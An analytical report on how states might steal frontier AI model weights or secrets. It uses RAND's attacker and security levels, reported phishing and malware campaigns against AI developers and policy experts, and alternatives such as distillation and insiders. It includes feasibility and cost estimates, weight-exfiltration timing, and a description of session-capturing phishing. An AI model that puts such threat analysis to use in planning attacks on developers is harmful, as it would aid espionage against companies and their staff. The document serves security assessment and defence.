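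So far, attackers seem to have gained more from AI than defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft's 2026 report on digital defence says attackers have the advantage because AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of their attacks. Microsoft has a reason to say this because it sells security products, but defenders might also be slower for practical reasons. An attacker can try a new tool the same day and ignore the damage if it fails, while a company has to test a fix before installing it because a faulty one could stop its own systems. US and other Western officials have warned that rushed repairs to flaws found by AI could themselves cause outages.

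Defenders will also automate unevenly. The FBI says Artex is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old internal tools, and that it can use a weak supplier to reach a better-protected customer. A company that can afford the best automated defence may therefore still be exposed through its less well-funded suppliers.

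## What an operation against an AI developer takes, and what has been seen

A well-run AI developer can close many of the gaps that automated tools look for, so a state that wants the developer's model weights may have to mount a large operation. RAND's five-step scale of attackers, published in 2024, is the best public guide to how large. It runs from OC1, an amateur working for several days with up to $1,000, to OC5, the most important operations of the most capable states. The definitions appear unchanged in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

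| Level | People | Time | Budget | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Many of the leading state groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
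| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

States also have resources that don't appear in these budgets, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. At OC5, RAND assumes infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

Stealing weights involves much larger files than most espionage. RAND notes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. At 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte takes 116 days to copy, and the attackers have to stay hidden the whole time. At 10 megabytes a second it takes 28 hours, but the attackers send a hundred times as much data each second.

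### A thousand experts

An OC5 operation would take a small share of China's workforce but a large share of the other states' workforces. The table compares RAND's estimate of 1,000 people for an OC5 operation, and 100 for an OC4 operation, with the workforce estimates given earlier.

| Workforce | Estimated size | Share taken by 1,000 people | Share taken by 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, whole program | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 2% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
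| China, operators (middle estimate) | 6,250 | 16% | 1.6% |
| North Korea, cyber personnel | 8,400 | 12% | 1.2% |
| North Korea, attack organisations | 1,700 | 59% | 6% |
| Russia, main hacking units | 600 to 3,000 | A third to more than all | 3 to 17% |
| Iran, hacking teams | 200 to 1,000 | All or more | 10 to 50% |

RAND infers from Wray's 50-to-1 ratio that there are more than 175,000 Chinese hackers, so 1,000 would be less than 0.6 percent of them. But that total is based on an FBI cyber staff of 3,500, and the bureau had only 1,981 employees of all kinds working on cyber investigations in 2019.

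Comparing RAND's 1,000 people with whole workforces makes an OC5 operation look easier than it is. Those 1,000 have skills years ahead of the public state of the art, and most of the 8,400 or 50,000 do not. If one in ten of China's operators were that skilled, China would have about 625, too few for a single operation on this scale. Some of the 1,000 would be case officers or burglars instead of hackers, so they would come from other parts of the intelligence services, which have their own work to do.

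Money may also be a tighter limit than personnel. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, presumably per year. If an OC5 operation spread its $1 billion over three years, it would take 42 to 83 percent of that budget but 12 percent of the personnel.

RAND's definitions classify operations by capability, not by the number of people working on them. An OC4 operation is one "roughly less capable than or comparable to" what 100 people could do in a year. RAND thinks the top states can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If each employed 100 people full-time for a year, 100 operations would take 10,000 people, more than three times the highest estimate for Russia's main units. Either Russia isn't among the top states or, more likely, its teams do the same work with fewer people because they already have tools, relays and exploits.

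RAND similarly argues that a state that has already paid for an exploit or a relay network can reuse it for very little money, though analysts often price an attack as if everything had to be developed from nothing. The main drawback of reuse is the risk of losing the exploit or network. Microsoft's estimate for the SolarWinds campaign, which is uncertain, is the only public one that puts a real operation at 1,000 people.

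### Level 3 out of 5

The size of the operation also depends on the target's defences. RAND matches each attacker category to a security level, from SL1 to SL5, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop OC3 attackers but not OC4 ones.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

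Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). It added that it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers. An outside rating could therefore be too low because it misses secret measures, or too high if staff don't follow the published ones. But Anthropic doesn't seem to dispute the main conclusion. In a risk report in August, it had acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed the same was true of every leading developer. OpenAI said that protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

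If the rating is right, a state could expect a reasonable chance of success from an OC4 operation, which takes a tenth of the people and a hundredth of the money of an OC5 operation. A state that already runs 100 OC4 operations a year would have to add only one or give up one of the others, though the one it gives up could be valuable because specialists are scarce.

Stealing a model would also be cheap compared with training one. If one attempt in five succeeded, each success would cost $50 million at RAND's maximum budget for OC4. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and today's leading developers spend far more. RAND (2024) gives the most capable states a better than 80 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, compared with under 20 percent for an amateur. These ratings assume a victim with the security of an average technology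 company and count a single useful step as a success, so the chance of getting all the way to the weights of a better-protected company is lower.

Raising a developer from SL3 to SL4 would increase the resources an attacker needs far more than the number of attack methods the developer must defend against. RAND rates only eight of 38 methods as beyond attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. If an OC4 operation could no longer succeed, the attacker would need up to ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money, and would have to persuade national leaders to make the company one of their few top priorities.

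Developers have reasons to hesitate before making that change. Rosen says it would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some protections at SL4 and SL5 may be impossible without government help. They would use the strictest ones to protect research secrets: government-style vetting, shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel.

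Some models may already be valuable enough to justify an OC5 operation. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though in a joint statement it and other American officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. According to Gupta, US officials had disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards, and the NSA said that adversaries were already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A spy agency that has stored years of intercepted messages might value such a tool more than any commercial use of AI. But it might not need the weights, because if the discovery is a mathematical method, a short document on a researcher's laptop could contain everything it needs.

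### Attacks on developers

The clearest public case of hackers targeting a frontier developer was a small attack in May 2024. A group sent malware to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to be connected to one leading American AI organisation, according to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*. Proofpoint, an email security company, calls the group UNK_SweetSpecter. The senders used a free email account and posed as a user who needed help with an AI tool and had described the problem in an attached file, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. Opening the file could install SugarGh0st, a customised version of an old program for controlling computers remotely.

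The group chose its targets precisely, but its malware was not technically sophisticated, and most of the email addresses it had used across its campaigns were publicly available. One competent person could probably have prepared the attack in a few weeks, which would make it OC2 on RAND's scale. Proofpoint did not name the organisation. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* later reported that the targets included OpenAI employees.

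The link to the Chinese state is also uncertain. Proofpoint found traces of the Chinese language in the group's work but could not tie the campaign to a state objective with high confidence. It thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It also noted that Reuters had reported on 8 May that the United States planned to limit Chinese access to the technology. But Proofpoint first observed the malicious files the same day, so the news is unlikely to have prompted the attack.

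In February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* stated that the company had seen no direct attacks by state-level groups on frontier models or generative AI products. The report was based on the last quarter of 2025, and its wording is narrow, since stealing a researcher's password isn't a direct attack on a model. Google also can't see everything that happens inside its competitors' networks.

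By September 2026 Google's assessment had changed. The company found that both state spies and criminals had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The targets included AI developers as well as governments, armed forces and health care organisations that use AI. Google described everything from model weights to computing allowances as "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft", as quoted by CNN. How much of the rise affected developers is unknown because there is no count of attempts against them.

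Criminals carried out some of the attacks seen so far. Extortion groups stole models, prompts and source code from technology, health care, pharmaceutical and media companies, and threatened to publish them. Another criminal group, UNC6780, planted malware in open-source software, collected passwords for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. AI developers also build on open-source software, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such attacks as highly feasible for attackers at every level. A state could buy a stolen password and avoid much of the work of getting in.

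### Attacks on researchers and policy experts

The evidence of state activity is stronger outside the frontier companies. Google described a campaign by UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, against AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. These institutions may hold useful methods or data, but they don't have a frontier developer's model weights. They are also easier to break into, so a team that can get into a university hospital may still be years away from being able to steal from OpenAI.

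UNC6508 may also steal computing power. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the group runs AI models inside cloud systems it has already broken into. The victim would then pay for the chips, and outsiders would have less chance to monitor what the hackers do with the model.

The best-documented campaign of 2026 targeted people who write about AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes it to TA419, a group the company considers aligned with China. In February, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. In July, it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and invited experts to join an AI advisory committee that didn't exist.

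Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes a campaign in which the first emails contained no links. Only people who replied received a link to a fake login page, which passed their password and one-time code on to Microsoft. The hackers could then capture the login session and open the victim's account. The fake browser window came from a free tool, and a custom script handled the login codes, so each victim would have taken little of an operator's time. Passkeys, which work only on the genuine website, should block this method. A developer that requires them is therefore a much harder target than a policy expert with an ordinary password.

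TA419's campaign is evidence of interest in American AI policy, but it is little evidence of demand for model weights. Proofpoint thinks the group probably wanted to understand American policy and regulation during disputes over export controls. The group has attacked think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, and Proofpoint calls the AI work an extension of its usual remit. Adding AI experts to the list probably required no new skills and took very little time from its other targets.

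| Date | Attacker | Target | Kind of target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UNK_SweetSpecter, Chinese-speaking | Fewer than ten people at or close to one American AI organisation | Developer | Emailed malware |
| February and July 2026 | TA419, aligned with China | American AI policy experts | Policy experts | Fake login pages |
| Reported September 2026 | UNC6508, Chinese | Academic, medical and military institutions | Researchers | Espionage inside networks |
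| April to June 2026 | Criminal extortion groups | Companies in several industries | Mostly users of AI | Data theft and ransom demands |

None of these cases involves a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The Financial Times report doesn't establish such a theft either, because the SL3 rating measures how well the companies could resist an attack, as newmoney's *Ευάλωτες σε Κινέζους χάκερ η OpenAI και η Anthropic* points out. The closest claim comes from researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. They said they had learned of an attack on a top technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. This second-hand account names neither the company nor the attacker, and "intellectual property" could mean many things besides weights.

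Model weights have leaked without a state being involved. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. These leaks don't show that a hacker could have stolen the weights from a company trying to keep them secret.

### Cheaper than breaking in

A state may not need to break in. The most widely used alternative is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.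 The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called the practice the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as an attack on China's AI industry. The American agencies may also be too ready to attribute China's progress to copying, since Washington was considering sanctions against the companies. But some of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 per account.

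Distillation costs far less than an OC4 operation. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $250,000, a fortieth of RAND's $10 million. The company still has to train its own model, and the agencies say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained this way. But AI engineers do the work, so it takes no time from the state's hackers and puts none of their exploits at risk.

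In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" matters because a model trained on another's answers can imitate the skills those answers display and still be worse at everything else. This kind of copying also requires access to the original model, so if a developer keeps its best model for its own staff, a rival state would have to steal the weights to get it.

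Better defences against distillation could therefore increase the demand for hacking. The agencies advise developers to verify customers' identities, vary their models' answers and quietly send suspected copiers to a weaker model. If these measures work, Chinese companies will gain less from distillation, and their government will have more reason to have its hackers steal what the companies can't access.

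Attackers can also avoid a difficult break-in by using insiders. RAND's 2024 study lists bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job applicants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later consulted 20 experts, whose top concern was human intelligence. The experts rated it as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, because it often takes only an employee who talks too freely.

An insider can help a state by passing on a developer's methods, without carrying out terabytes of weights. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. If that pace still holds, a state that learned a year's worth of a developer's methods could train an equally good model for about a third of the computing cost, saving about $100 million on a $150 million training run. The state would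 still need chips and capable engineers. Recruiting an insider also takes time and shifts work from hackers to skilled intelligence officers.

A state can obtain open-weight models without espionage because their developers publish the weights. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Chinese developers are producing increasingly capable ones, which the state can run without foreign restrictions. The better these models are, the less China gains by stealing an American one. If China's own models would match an American model within eight months, stealing it gains China at most eight months, minus the time needed to get it running. The gain shrinks further if the theft takes a year, as an OC4 operation may.

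| Route | What the state gets | Who does most of the work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Weights or research secrets | Operators and specialists | Scarce skills and the risk of exposure |
| Distillation | An imitation of a model that outsiders can use | AI company engineers | Can't reach unreleased models |
| Insiders | Methods, code and perhaps weights | Intelligence officers | Slow and risky recruitment |
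| Open-weight models | A complete model | AI company engineers | Usually behind the best closed models |

These routes can also support each other. An insider can tell hackers where the weights are, and engineers who have distilled a model will know which of its abilities they failed to copy. Across everything a state wants from AI, though, the routes other than hacking probably reduce the demand for difficult intrusions. The remaining demand is likely to concern unreleased models and abilities with military or intelligence uses.

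### Why so few cases are public

The short list of attacks on developers could mean that states are making little effort. The substitutes give them a reason to wait, and the known attacks took few resources. But the list also depends on who was looking. Proofpoint protects email, so it finds phishing. An operation that began with a bribed employee or a flaw in a firewall would not show up in its data.

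Good defence is a less convincing explanation. It may explain why crude attacks failed, but if the companies are at or below SL3, it can't explain the absence of successful OC4 operations. Strong defences should also produce a record of failed attempts, though the companies may be keeping such records private, as Anthropic does with details of its security controls.

Poor detection is more plausible. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. CrowdStrike found in June 2026 that Chinese hackers had posed the greatest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, according to Khaleej Times. Those hackers are unlikely to have spared the companies whose technology China's AI industry most wants.

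Most serious intrusions at AI developers could stay hidden from the public. If each had a 20 percent chance of discovery within a year, and half of the discoveries became public, each intrusion would have a 10 percent chance of reaching the news.

| Serious intrusions in a year | Chance that none becomes public |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 4% |

Under these assumptions, the lack of public cases is good evidence against 30 serious intrusions a year and almost no evidence against three. The percentages are guesses, and discoveries would come in clusters if a team reused its tools. Still, a state needs only one success to get the weights, so even a few operations matter, and that few can escape notice.

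A successful theft might stay hidden even after the state began to use the model, because the state could run the weights on its own computers, where no outsider would see them. If a Chinese company later released a model that resembled an American one, investigators would probably suspect distillation first.
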